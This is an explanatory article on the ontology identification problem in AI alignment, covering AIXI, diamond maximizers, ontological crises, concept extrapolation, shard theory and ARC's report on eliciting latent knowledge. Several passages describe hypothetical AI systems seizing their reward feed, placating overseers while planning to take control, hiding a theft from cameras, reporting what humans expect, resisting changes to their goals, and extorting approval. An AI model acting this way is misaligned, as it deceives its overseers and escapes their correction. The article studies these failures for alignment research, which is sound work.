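# The ontology identification problem: finding human concepts in an AI's world model

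## The problem and its original statement

The ontology identification problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. It arises with systems that learn their own model of the world. A designer who wants such a system to make diamonds, or to keep people healthy, has to connect the goal to whatever represents diamonds or people in that model, which the designer did not write and may be unable to read. The connection also has to keep working when the system learns more and its model changes.

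An agent's world model is the part that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen. The model's ontology is the kinds of things and states it uses to describe the world. For example, one weather model might describe fronts and storms, while another describes the temperature and pressure at each point of a grid. This is the word's meaning in computer science. Pärnpuu (2016) points out in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that philosophers use "ontology" for the study of the nature of reality.

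A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent predicts what each available action would lead to and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It makes these predictions in the terms of its world model, which may differ from the terms of the utility function. If the model represents the weather as a grid of air pressures, a utility function based on the number of storms can't be evaluated until someone supplies a rule for recognizing a storm in the grid. Ontology identification means finding, in a world model, the things that a goal refers to.

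Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory of advanced AI, formulated the problem. De Blanc (2011) wrote about agents that replace the ontology in which their goal makes sense, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) then made the problem part of a broader argument about what it means for an agent to succeed. MIRI's *New report* notice introduced this paper as the fifth of six that set out the institute's research agenda.

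### AIXI and the reward it observes

Soares starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. On each turn AIXI receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1, and responds with an action. AIXI does not know what produces its observations, so it considers every computable explanation. Each explanation is a Turing machine, an idealized computer program, that takes the agent's actions so far and outputs the next observation.

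AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations. A machine that takes *n* bits to specify starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so a 10-bit machine gets about one part in a thousand and a 20-bit machine about one part in a million. When an observation arrives, AIXI discards every machine that predicted something else. It then considers every sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon, uses the weights to combine the rewards that the surviving machines predict for each sequence, and performs the first action of the best one. This calculation is uncomputable, but AIXI serves as a standard because it is the ideal answer to a precisely stated problem.

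Shane Legg and Hutter later turned that problem into a measure of intelligence. In simplified notation, the score of an agent A is

LH(A) = Σ 2^(−n) × R(A, M)

where the sum runs over environments M, *n* is the number of bits it takes to specify M, and R(A, M) is the total reward that A observes in M. The definition admits only environments in which that total stays between 0 and 1.

This score counts only the rewards the agent observes, and Soares argues that this makes it the wrong score for an agent with a goal in the world. Suppose designers who want people to be happy give an agent a video feed as input and reward it only when smiling human faces appear on the screen. An agent that scores well will very likely take control of the feed, for instance by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keeping it there, because this is easier than making people happy.

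Having humans hand out the reward does not help for long. They can penalize the agent whenever they catch it trying to seize the reward channel, which may restrain it for a time. But once the agent's leading hypotheses all imply that humans control the channel, a sufficiently capable agent does best by keeping them satisfied while it looks for a way to take the channel from them. Better sensors would not solve the problem either. An agent that maximizes reward achieves the intended goal only if doing so is the easiest way to produce the reward signal, and designers would have to guarantee this against strategies they never thought of. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that worked as a radio, amplifying signals from nearby computers. The search was not an agent with a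 reward channel to seize, so the example supports only the narrower claim that optimization finds solutions its designers had not considered.

The score therefore has to depend on the environment's actual history, which in Hutter's setting consists of a Turing machine and a record of observations and actions. People's goals concern things like money, efficient flight patterns or flourishing humans, and it is far from clear how to measure these from that machine and record.

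To set aside philosophical doubts about what people's goals are, Soares substitutes a goal that physics seems to define exactly. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. (Atoms in a covalent bond share electrons, and carbon bonded in this way is diamond.) The difficulty is counting these atoms. The environment's history contains symbols on a tape and rules for rewriting them. If the machine models the world in atomic detail, some pattern among the symbols stands for atoms, but one still needs a way to tell which pattern it is.

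Soares finds it plausible that the pattern exists, because any detailed model of a world with diamonds ought to have some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be messy. A quantum-mechanical model would represent atoms in about the way an atomic model represents water, through a convoluted mapping with many edge cases. The right physics may also be one that no human has yet thought of, so a mapping written for today's physics would not be enough. The problem arises before anyone tries to build the agent, because without the mapping one cannot state what doing well would mean for it.

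### What the choice of diamond assumes away

The longest early treatment is *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained topics in mathematics and AI alignment. Arbital's *By Likes* index lists Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as the author. The article was online by February 2, 2016, when Pärnpuu consulted it. Yudkowsky asks how to program a diamond maximizer, an imagined agent whose only goal is to turn as much matter as possible into diamond. He assumes the program has unlimited computing power.

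These choices simplify the problem. Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Diamond maximizer*, a companion page, that a crisp goal should avoid both the difficulty of conveying complicated human values and the danger that the highest-scoring outcome is something nobody would call a diamond. He counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, regardless of how many neutrons it has. Nobody knows how to write the program even assuming unlimited computing power, so the obstacle is not just a shortage of hardware.

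Yudkowsky simplifies the problem further with what he calls the unreflective diamond maximizer. It runs on a computer that interacts with the physical world only through its inputs and outputs, and it meets no other agents like itself, so it doesn't need to reason about its own hardware or about opponents who can predict it. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is plausibly ontology identification alone. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on the page that it was a good example to have, but doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about.

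A programmer writing a utility function that counts diamond still doesn't fully know what diamond is made of or how the AI's model represents it. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something unknown. In *ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies the article, Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who shows the AI graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond, and notes which parts of the model become active. The AI then revises its internal representation to save computation, and the programmer no longer knows which parts represent diamond. Yudkowsky expects such revisions to cause this problem in a real project well before its AI discovers new physics.

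AIXI is an extreme case of an unreadable model. Programmers understand what a machine's output means because they compare it with the bits from a webcam, but everything between input and output is a black box. Yudkowsky's most far-fetched illustration is a machine that predicts the webcam well by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, then inducing that civilization to make the predictions. To extract the amount of diamond from this machine, a utility function would have to decode the universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and locate among them an estimate of the diamond in the outside world, if there is one.

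Rewarding the agent for *pictures* of diamonds, which the programmers do understand, fails for the reason Soares gave. The agent could build a device that takes over its webcam and shows it pictures of diamonds indefinitely. It would then collect full reward without increasing the amount of diamond in the world.

### AIXI-atomic

Programmers who cannot read arbitrary programs could restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Yudkowsky's Arbital article describes such an agent, AIXI-atomic. Its programmers know the physics of about 1900, in which atoms are indivisible. Every hypothesis the agent can consider is a simulated universe of such atoms, in a single fixed format. Carbon is type 6, and each atom has a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts type-6 atoms whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 atoms.

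The example assumes that AIXI-atomic has everything else it needs. Its simulated physics reproduces every phenomenon the programmers have observed, using ad hoc rules where necessary. It can translate simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into the data it will receive. It updates on evidence as AIXI does, predicts how much diamond would follow from each action, and picks the action with the highest expected amount. The question is whether running this program in our universe would produce diamonds.

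Our universe runs on nuclear and quantum physics, but the agent's hypotheses all assume indivisible atoms, so none of them directly describes our universe. Eventually the agent sees the results of nuclear experiments. A sensible agent that wanted diamonds would conclude that "carbon atom" had always meant a nucleus with six protons, and would keep pursuing diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this reinterpretation utility rebinding, and AIXI-atomic isn't designed to do it. It has to explain the experiments with indivisible atoms, and the simplest such explanation is probably an enormous computer, made of these atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam.

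The explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts the data, and no simpler permitted hypothesis does. The utility function then counts type-6 atoms only in the imagined outer universe that contains the giant computer. In this model, the diamonds in our world, which the designers would call real, are details of a simulation and add no utility. The agent chooses its actions for their effect on diamond in the outer universe. Yudkowsky admits that the resulting behavior is not obvious.

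Allowing the agent to believe in nuclear physics does not repair this if the utility function stays as it was. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(h) × U(a, h)

summed over hypotheses *h*, where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis and U(a, h) the diamond count if the agent does *a* and *h* is true. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 99.9999% to nuclear universes, but the function finds no type-6 atoms there and returns zero. Those universes then contribute zero to every action. The choice between actions rests entirely on the remaining 0.0001%, the universes with indivisible carbon. In Yudkowsky's terms, giving a class of universes no probability and giving them constant utility produce the same behavior.

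Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics and would not make this particular mistake, but Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century, which is too short a time to conclude that physics has no deeper level. The AIXI-atomic thought experiment shows that an agent can reason flawlessly from its evidence and still end up with a goal that refers to nothing its designers meant. It concerns an impossible computer and gives no estimate of how likely such a failure is in a real system.

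### Candidate routes

Yudkowsky had no formula to offer for getting this right. He listed directions for research, each with the difficulty he foresaw.

The most basic approach is to restrict the hypotheses less severely than AIXI-atomic does, to a language that is readable but still expressive. His example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a graph of variables, repeated over time, in which arrows show which variables each one directly depends on. He believes that such networks can represent any Turing machine with bounded memory, so they lose little explanatory power. If they are read as causal models, a utility function can also refer to "the cause of this picture", a phrase with no meaning for an arbitrary program. The hope is that in a rich enough causal language, the best explanation of the data would already contain diamond as one of its categories. But the network that best fits the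 data could instead simulate some other program that in turn simulates the world, and the diamonds would be as hard to find as before.

Even if the model's language were readable, the programmers would still have to find diamond in it. One method is to search for a structure that fits a description. Carbon would be anything made of six each of three kinds of smaller thing (electrons, protons and neutrons), and diamond would be carbon atoms each bonded to four others in a tetrahedral arrangement. The programmers can rerun the search whenever the model changes, but they have to understand the representation well enough to guess what carbon would look like in it. The description also has to settle cases they may never have considered. This one excludes carbon-14, which has eight neutrons, although the *Diamond maximizer* page counts it as carbon. The choice hardly matters for diamonds, but Yudkowsky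 compares it with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where redefining a category in terms of its parts decides a moral question.

Another method is to give the agent pictures labeled as diamonds or non-diamonds and define diamond as whatever causes the diamond pictures. But a picture has many causes, including the light reaching the lens, the stone, the geological pressure that formed the stone and the laws of physics. Several well-chosen sets of labeled data might together single out the stone, but Yudkowsky leaves open which sets would do so. The definition would also have to exclude every other white, sparkly thing, even when a powerful agent is searching for the easiest way to satisfy it. He adds a stranger worry, which he attributes to Christiano. An agent able to reason about distant superintelligences might realize that these superintelligences could be running many simulations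 of agents in its position. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the superintelligences decided to make it.

When a search turns up several candidates, Yudkowsky prefers that the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a weighted mixture of the candidates. But the agent must first find the programmers in its model. If its instructions describe them in terms of carbon atoms and its new physics has only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them. Defining the programmers by what appears on a certain webcam brings back the problem of seized inputs. The *ontology identification* tutorial warns that a botched identification could disable the mechanism meant to correct it. Yudkowsky suggests that programmers may be easier to describe than most things, since they are the agents that caused the AI's code to exist.

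He was more hopeful about systems that change little. Programmers may be able to maintain the connection by hand if an AI runs on fixed algorithms with a representation known in advance, or if they can read each revision as quickly as the AI makes it. For the general case, he proposed starting very small, with an agent that learns a simple network and has a goal about the cause of the cause of its sensory data. Later versions would add information that changes the model.

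A reader's comment on the Arbital article disputes the whole framing. The commenter argues that diamond is so easy to define that it tempts people to write out a model of the world and point at a part of it, a strategy that everyone already considers hopeless for real systems. The commenter expects a real system to learn what "programmer" means from its perceptions, and to apply the word under a new physics through the same learning. Six months later the commenter still held this view and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection. This is a strong objection to hand-written definitions, but the commenter assumes that the system learns to identify the thing itself, when the evidence for the thing would fit the same training data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later posed this problem using the example of a diamond in a vault. The commenter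 granted that making an agent care about the world itself, and not only about its perceptions, looks like a genuine problem, and objected mainly to the article's way of describing and attacking it.

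## Keeping a goal when the world model changes

Suppose programmers have found diamond in an AI's world model and defined its utility function in terms of that representation. If the AI then replaces the model, the utility function may no longer refer to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal makes sense in its old ontology but has no clear meaning in the new one. In his example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't represent atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal, even though it understands the region better. Before the agent can compare plans, a person or a rule has to redefine the utility function for the new model, a step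 Yudkowsky calls utility rebinding.

Finding a concept in a fixed model is a different task, because there the programmer doesn't know which part of the model represents diamond. In an ontological crisis, the programmer may have written the old model by hand and know what every part of it means, but not know how those parts correspond to the new model's. An agent can also go wrong without an ontological crisis. AIXI-atomic can't stop modeling the world as made of indivisible atoms, so its goal stays well defined but no longer refers to our world.

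Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontological crisis" covers several different problems. Sometimes the new model describes the same things in finer detail, as when subatomic physics replaces atomic physics. Sometimes the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. And sometimes the agent discovers that its goal refers to nothing, such as finding a sister who does not exist, so the goal cannot be translated into the new model.

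Rebinding can also decide questions that the old goal left open, such as whether carbon-14 counts toward the goal. The old goal doesn't settle this because all carbon is alike in a model with indivisible atoms.

Yudkowsky uses chimpanzees as a moral parallel. People who care about persons learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. A chimpanzee can plan and feel empathy, but it has a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. Someone who knew these facts would still have to decide how much a chimpanzee matters, and an automatic rebinding rule could settle that without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that a formal rule might handle the clear cases, such as ordinary carbon-12, and refer the doubtful ones to the programmers.

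### Translating the utility function

De Blanc looks for a rule that depends only on the structure of the two models. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent makes an observation. For each action *x*, a matrix Tˣ holds the probability of each new state given the previous one. A matrix A holds the probability of each observation given the new state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

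The method needs a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state, φ gives a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The translated utility function, written U∘φ, scores a new state *s* by averaging over old states *t*:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(t|s) × U(t)

A new state that corresponds half to an old state worth 1 and half to one worth 0 is therefore worth 0.5.

To choose φ, de Blanc introduces a companion map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which may not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other through these maps. Suppose we translate a new state into the old model with φ, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate that prediction back with φ⁻¹. This should give nearly the same answer as the new model's direct prediction, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should approximate T₁ˣ. The same should hold with the models swapped. The models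 should also agree about observations, so A₀φ should approximate A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should approximate A₀.

De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, this is Σ p log(p/q). It is zero when the two are equal and grows large when *q* gives little probability to something that *p* makes likely. D adds up the divergences between matching columns of two matrices, and the best maps minimize

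Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the observation terms. The sizes of the matrices rule this out, and the paper's text supports the version given here.)

His one worked example is a corridor. The agent believes it has four cells. It can move left or right, stays put if it walks into an end wall, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other cell has utility 0. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search from ten random starting points, and the best result was this map:

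| Cell in the new model | Corresponding old cell | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The ends match cleanly because of the observation terms. The agent sees the right-end signal only at the right end, so pairing the new right end with any other old cell would make the old model predict the wrong observation. The cells in between look identical, so only the effects of moving distinguish them.

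De Blanc allows that one could, at a stretch, want the agent to stop one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. The old goal could refer to either the end of the corridor or the fourth cell. The method picks the end because the agent's sensors distinguish it, which is a sensible tiebreaker but doesn't come from the goal.

He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds better when starting from the old model, whose two middle cells return to themselves with a probability of about 85%, than from the new model, whose middle cell does so only 28% of the time. A goal of standing exactly in the middle would survive much less well than a goal of standing at one end.

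De Blanc presented the method as a starting point for work on the subject and called it ad hoc. It is too slow for large ontologies, assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same, and does not yet handle continuous models or models with different time steps. The search also found several local optima even in a corridor of five cells.

Another objection is that U∘φ may be the wrong utility function even when φ is a good map. Suppose an agent thinks a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and prefers higher numbers. It then discovers that there are a hundred. If φ drops the last digit, positions 90 to 99 all receive utility 9, and the agent has no reason to go from 90 to 99. A probabilistic φ can smooth out such steps, but someone still has to decide whether a smooth function is better than a stepped one, or a simple one better than a complicated one, because U doesn't include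 preferences about utility functions. U also doesn't specify how an agent that avoids gambling with one resource should treat another that it discovers later.

The search for φ may sometimes be unnecessary, because the evidence for a new theory often suggests how to translate the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities. But those rules don't settle what an agent that wants to maximize pleasure over time should do once time depends on the observer's motion.

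### Extending the concept

De Blanc's rule returns a single utility function even when the old goal supports several. In 2020, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed looking for that ambiguity directly. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that always occurred together no longer do, so a concept that relied on them loses its clear meaning. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as an example. Before the 20th century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain followed. A police AI that used this definition today would arrest surgeons for performing heart transplants.

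In Armstrong's formal version, a model consists of a set of features, the environments where it applies, and probabilities that connect the features. When a better model replaces it, the old reward function can have many extensions that agree with it wherever the old model applied. If the old function counted deaths, one extension might count stopped hearts and another dead brains. The reward function splinters if several simple extensions disagree in the new environments. The definition requires simple extensions because a function that counts every death except one particular person's could also fit the old data. Armstrong left the exact meaning of "simple" open.

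An agent can use the definition by comparing extensions of its reward function and noticing when they start to disagree. It can then act cautiously or ask a human. Armstrong thinks this is more practical than seeking a definition for every possible universe, since the agent only has to get from one imperfect model to the next. AIXI, by contrast, moves from Newtonian to quantum explanations by changing the weights of its programs, as it does after every observation, and nothing in the algorithm marks this change as special.

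Splintering is a broader idea than an ontological crisis because it includes failures where the world changes but the model stays the same. For example, an image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will probably fail on a white cat, although it still uses the same features. Evidence about this kind of failure is therefore only partly relevant to agents that replace their ontology.

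Franklin and colleagues call the remedy concept extrapolation, extending a concept to new situations while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. One way to attempt this is to generate several candidate extensions and choose among them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2023) do this for classifiers in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their system learns several hypotheses that all do well on the training data but make different predictions on new inputs, then uses a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels, to select one.

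In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on an agent that plays the video game CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had shown that agents trained with the coin always at the right end of the level learn to run to that end. When the coin is elsewhere, they still play competently but pass it by.

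Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that kept moving right, with random jumps, got the coin in 55.50%, so the trained agent was probably picking up coins that happened to be in its way.

Their alternative used ACE, a proprietary algorithm for concept extrapolation from the company Aligned AI. After the same kind of training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving rewards. From the images, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin. An agent that maximized their average got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. In another version, a human looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the one for getting the coin. An agent trained on that candidate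 got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels.

These gains are real, and much of the best result comes from a single human choice. But even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and there were only two candidates, one of which was right. The world model's basic terms also never changed, since both candidates were functions of the same game images.

Varied training can also prevent the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere. This remedy requires designers to know which feature to vary and to have examples in which it varies. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) address the harder case in which the misleading feature matches the right one in every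 labeled example. Their method again learns several concepts that fit the old data but disagree on new inputs. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that the performance of such methods depends heavily on the distribution of the data. This is a weakness because an agent in an unfamiliar world has little control over that distribution.

### Training the goal instead of writing it

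Both approaches above are ways to carry over a goal that someone has already specified. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, doubts that specification is the right place to start. With Quintin Pope, he developed shard theory, which began as an account of human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc, reinforcement creates shards, which influence decisions when particular contexts activate them. For example, someone who feels rewarded when a friend smiles becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke.

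Turner criticizes the usual approach because it requires a reward function that scores every imaginable outcome correctly, which Turner regards as hopeless. If reward only strengthens the computations that preceded it, a trained agent need not have reward as its goal. Designers would then only need rewards that strengthen the right concept during training.

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, applied this to Yudkowsky's test case. He tells a story in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes a great many diamonds. He does not aim for a pure maximizer, which he considers extremely hard to build, and within the story he doesn't mind if the AI kills everyone. The argument depends on a series of premises:

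- **The model contains diamond.** The AI first learns to predict a large body of data with plenty of diamonds in it, and to imitate humans who walk toward them. Turner relies here on the hypothesis that such learning yields humanlike concepts.
- **Reward attaches to that concept.** The AI then receives reward for approaching diamonds and a penalty for approaching sapphires, chairs or other shiny white objects. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be a rule like "if there is a diamond, move toward it". The AI is still too simple to understand its training, so it cannot fake the right behavior.
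- **The concept survives learning.** The tasks get harder, from simulated chess games to difficult real-world mazes, but each ends with a diamond and a reward. Because the diamond concept keeps contributing to success, training has little reason to replace it with an alien one.
- **The AI protects its goal.** Once it understands how training changes it, it sees that losing interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, and it prevents this.
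- **The final goal still includes diamonds.** The AI's other shards, for power or games perhaps, settle their conflicts with the diamond shard, which is the strongest.

On this account, nobody has to decide how pure a diamond must be. The AI steers toward typical diamonds, much as people value friendship without defining it. Turner thinks a reflective agent would also reject a plan to find something that merely triggers its diamond concept very strongly, because it would predict that the plan leads to no diamonds. Similarly, a person who wants to see friends would reject a plan to hallucinate them, because the predicted result contains no friends.

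The story does not rule out ontological crises, and Turner lists one among his open questions. An AI that believes it is a robot may discover that it is a program spread across a server farm, and it is unclear what "being near diamonds" would then mean to it. A commenter questioned the third premise, that early lessons shape later ones, because in very large networks each update makes a smaller change, and training might strengthen every concept that predicts reward instead of favoring the one that came first.

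Soares replied in 2022 that the plan breaks down at several points. An agent trained only around diamonds would never become very intelligent, and training it on tasks that demand real thought would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent might also come to care about glitter, cut stones or being close to diamonds, rather than about diamonds themselves. His most serious objection is that the strength of a diamond shard during training is poor evidence that it will survive when the agent reflects on its conflicting motives. Someone can take loud pleasure in mocking an opposing group and feel only a faint unease about it, yet the unease may win after reflection. Soares adds that researchers were meant to learn from the original problem how to aim an idealized mind at a target, and that they would not learn this by training an agent around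 diamonds and hoping for the best.

Turner answered that his curriculum already includes demanding tasks, and that other goals are harmless as long as the diamond shard stays strong. He agreed that substitutes like glitter are one of his main worries, but thinks fairly simple measures could deal with them. He argued that an agent that chooses mainly by the number of diamonds would not adopt a new goal that leads to fewer diamonds when it reflected on its goals. He conceded that this argument needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. He also thinks that maximizing diamonds was the wrong problem to set.

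Turner's argument about reflection is persuasive for an agent that already values diamonds above all else and has a sound concept of diamond, but Soares doubts that training would produce such an agent. The CoinRun experiments offer a little evidence about the early steps toward one. Agents rewarded for reaching the coin did not learn to pursue it when it was always at the end of the level, but they did when its position varied during training. Turner's sapphires and chairs serve the same purpose as moving the coin, but they can separate diamond only from substitutes the designers think of. The CoinRun experiments also did not test agents that reflect on their own values.

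Later writing continues the disagreement. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AI developers to natural selection, which shaped human desires without making people want what it selected for. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* replies that evolution could not have made people want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. AIs plausibly acquire concepts like honesty early in training, which makes their motives more likely to involve those concepts. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* calls for reexamining the theory now that AI models write out some of their reasoning.

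Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes a trade-off between the risks of continuing to adjust an AI's desires and the risks of stopping. If training continues to adjust them, they match the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might learn to extort it. Stopping the adjustments, as Turner's AI does when it protects its goal, avoids this. But the AI then has to apply desires it formed in a simpler world to whatever it discovers later, with no further reward to correct it. Byrnes counts ontological crises among the main dangers of stopping, and he doesn't propose a way to resolve the trade-off.

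## The translation problem in ARC's report on latent knowledge

Designers who can't be sure what goal an AI has might still be able to use its knowledge. If its world model represents a theft, people could ask about the theft and reject the plan that leads to it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly. Knowledge is latent when a model uses it to make predictions but doesn't reveal it in its output. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), usually called the ELK report, moved the discussion from idealized agents like AIXI to neural networks that learn by gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors through many small adjustments.

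### The SmartVault

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can't operate all the machinery, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

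The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, and the plan would be too complicated for people to follow. But the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account to predict the footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

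People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI takes over.

To study how this could fail, ARC assumes that the predictor and the humans each reason with a Bayes net, which Yudkowsky had suggested as a readable language for hypotheses. The predictor fixes the nodes for the past footage and the planned actions, computes probabilities for all the others, and reads off the future footage. It might have a node for the contents of every point in space, while a human has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Real predictors are messier, but ARC wants a method that works however the predictor reasons, so it has to work in this simple case.

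One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the human's nodes from the predictor's. It could go through the points in space, find the diamond and set the human's location node to match. Another, the human simulator, takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a human who saw them would believe and answers with that.

Suppose, for example, that people expect the diamond to stay in the vault with a probability of 90%, and that they expect a robber who takes it to leave a perfect image on the camera 1% of the time. If the video shows a diamond and the actions tell them nothing, they conclude that the diamond is there with a probability of

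0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 99.9%

The human simulator answers yes. If the predictor's own nodes put the diamond in the robber's pack, the direct translator answers no.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
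| A robber hides the theft behind an obvious screen | Screen with visible edges | No | No |
| A robber hides the theft perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the two reporters, and people can't supply the correct label for it. Both reporters are always right on the other rows, so the training data gives no reason to prefer the honest one. If a labeler makes a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake. ARC mostly assumes no such mistakes, since the problem is hard enough without them.

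Christiano and colleagues find the same weakness in de Blanc's method, which looks for maps that let two world models reproduce each other's predictions. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the state in the human's model that best reproduces the footage is one where the diamond is safe, so the method would choose that state.

### How "diamond" can drop out of the model

ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which it fails. The situation may be unlikely, but it must be consistent, and the AI must give a clearly wrong answer even though it knows the right one.

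After the failure above, the builder first proposes getting better data by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then label the results. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts and checks for every trick a person might devise. That reporter would fail only later, when the AI exploited something people don't understand, such as an unfamiliar effect in transistors.

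AI assistants could help people understand more by doing experiments and explaining the results. But gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more efficiently than any process people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might cost much less to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. ARC wants a method that adds little to the cost of training, because developers would otherwise have an incentive not to use it.

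The third proposal, imitative generalization, uses machine learning to search for the change to the humans' Bayes net that most improves their predictions. Ideally, this would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the most predictive net contains neither concept. People could use it to predict the footage but not to tell whether the diamond was in the room. ARC calls this counterexample ontology mismatch.

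ARC doesn't consider the translation problem hopeless. If aliens gave us the code of a simulation that contained our world, we might need only a few years to work out which parts were everyday objects, even if discovering the code ourselves would have taken millennia. The right correspondence might be obvious once someone had found it. But ARC can't yet explain how people would recognize it in an arbitrary Bayes net, and a careless search could return the human simulator again.

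### ARC's narrower problem

Christiano and colleagues reserve the term "ontology identification" for cases where the AI makes predictions by inference in a probabilistic model, such as a Bayes net, and the main difficulty is working out how this model corresponds to the human one. Eliciting latent knowledge also covers other predictors, such as those that run a learning process of their own. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

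ARC credits MIRI's researchers with working on the problem long before it did, and says it uses the term "ontology identification" in roughly the same way. But MIRI's discussions often focus on edge cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, while ARC wants correct answers only where the right answer is clear. For example, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, but ARC sets aside the case where the diamond's carbon atoms are replaced one by one over many years. ARC also studies a predictor trained by gradient descent, while de Blanc studied an agent that changes its ontology as it learns. ARC is also less confident that the inside of a predictor will resemble what people usually call a world model.

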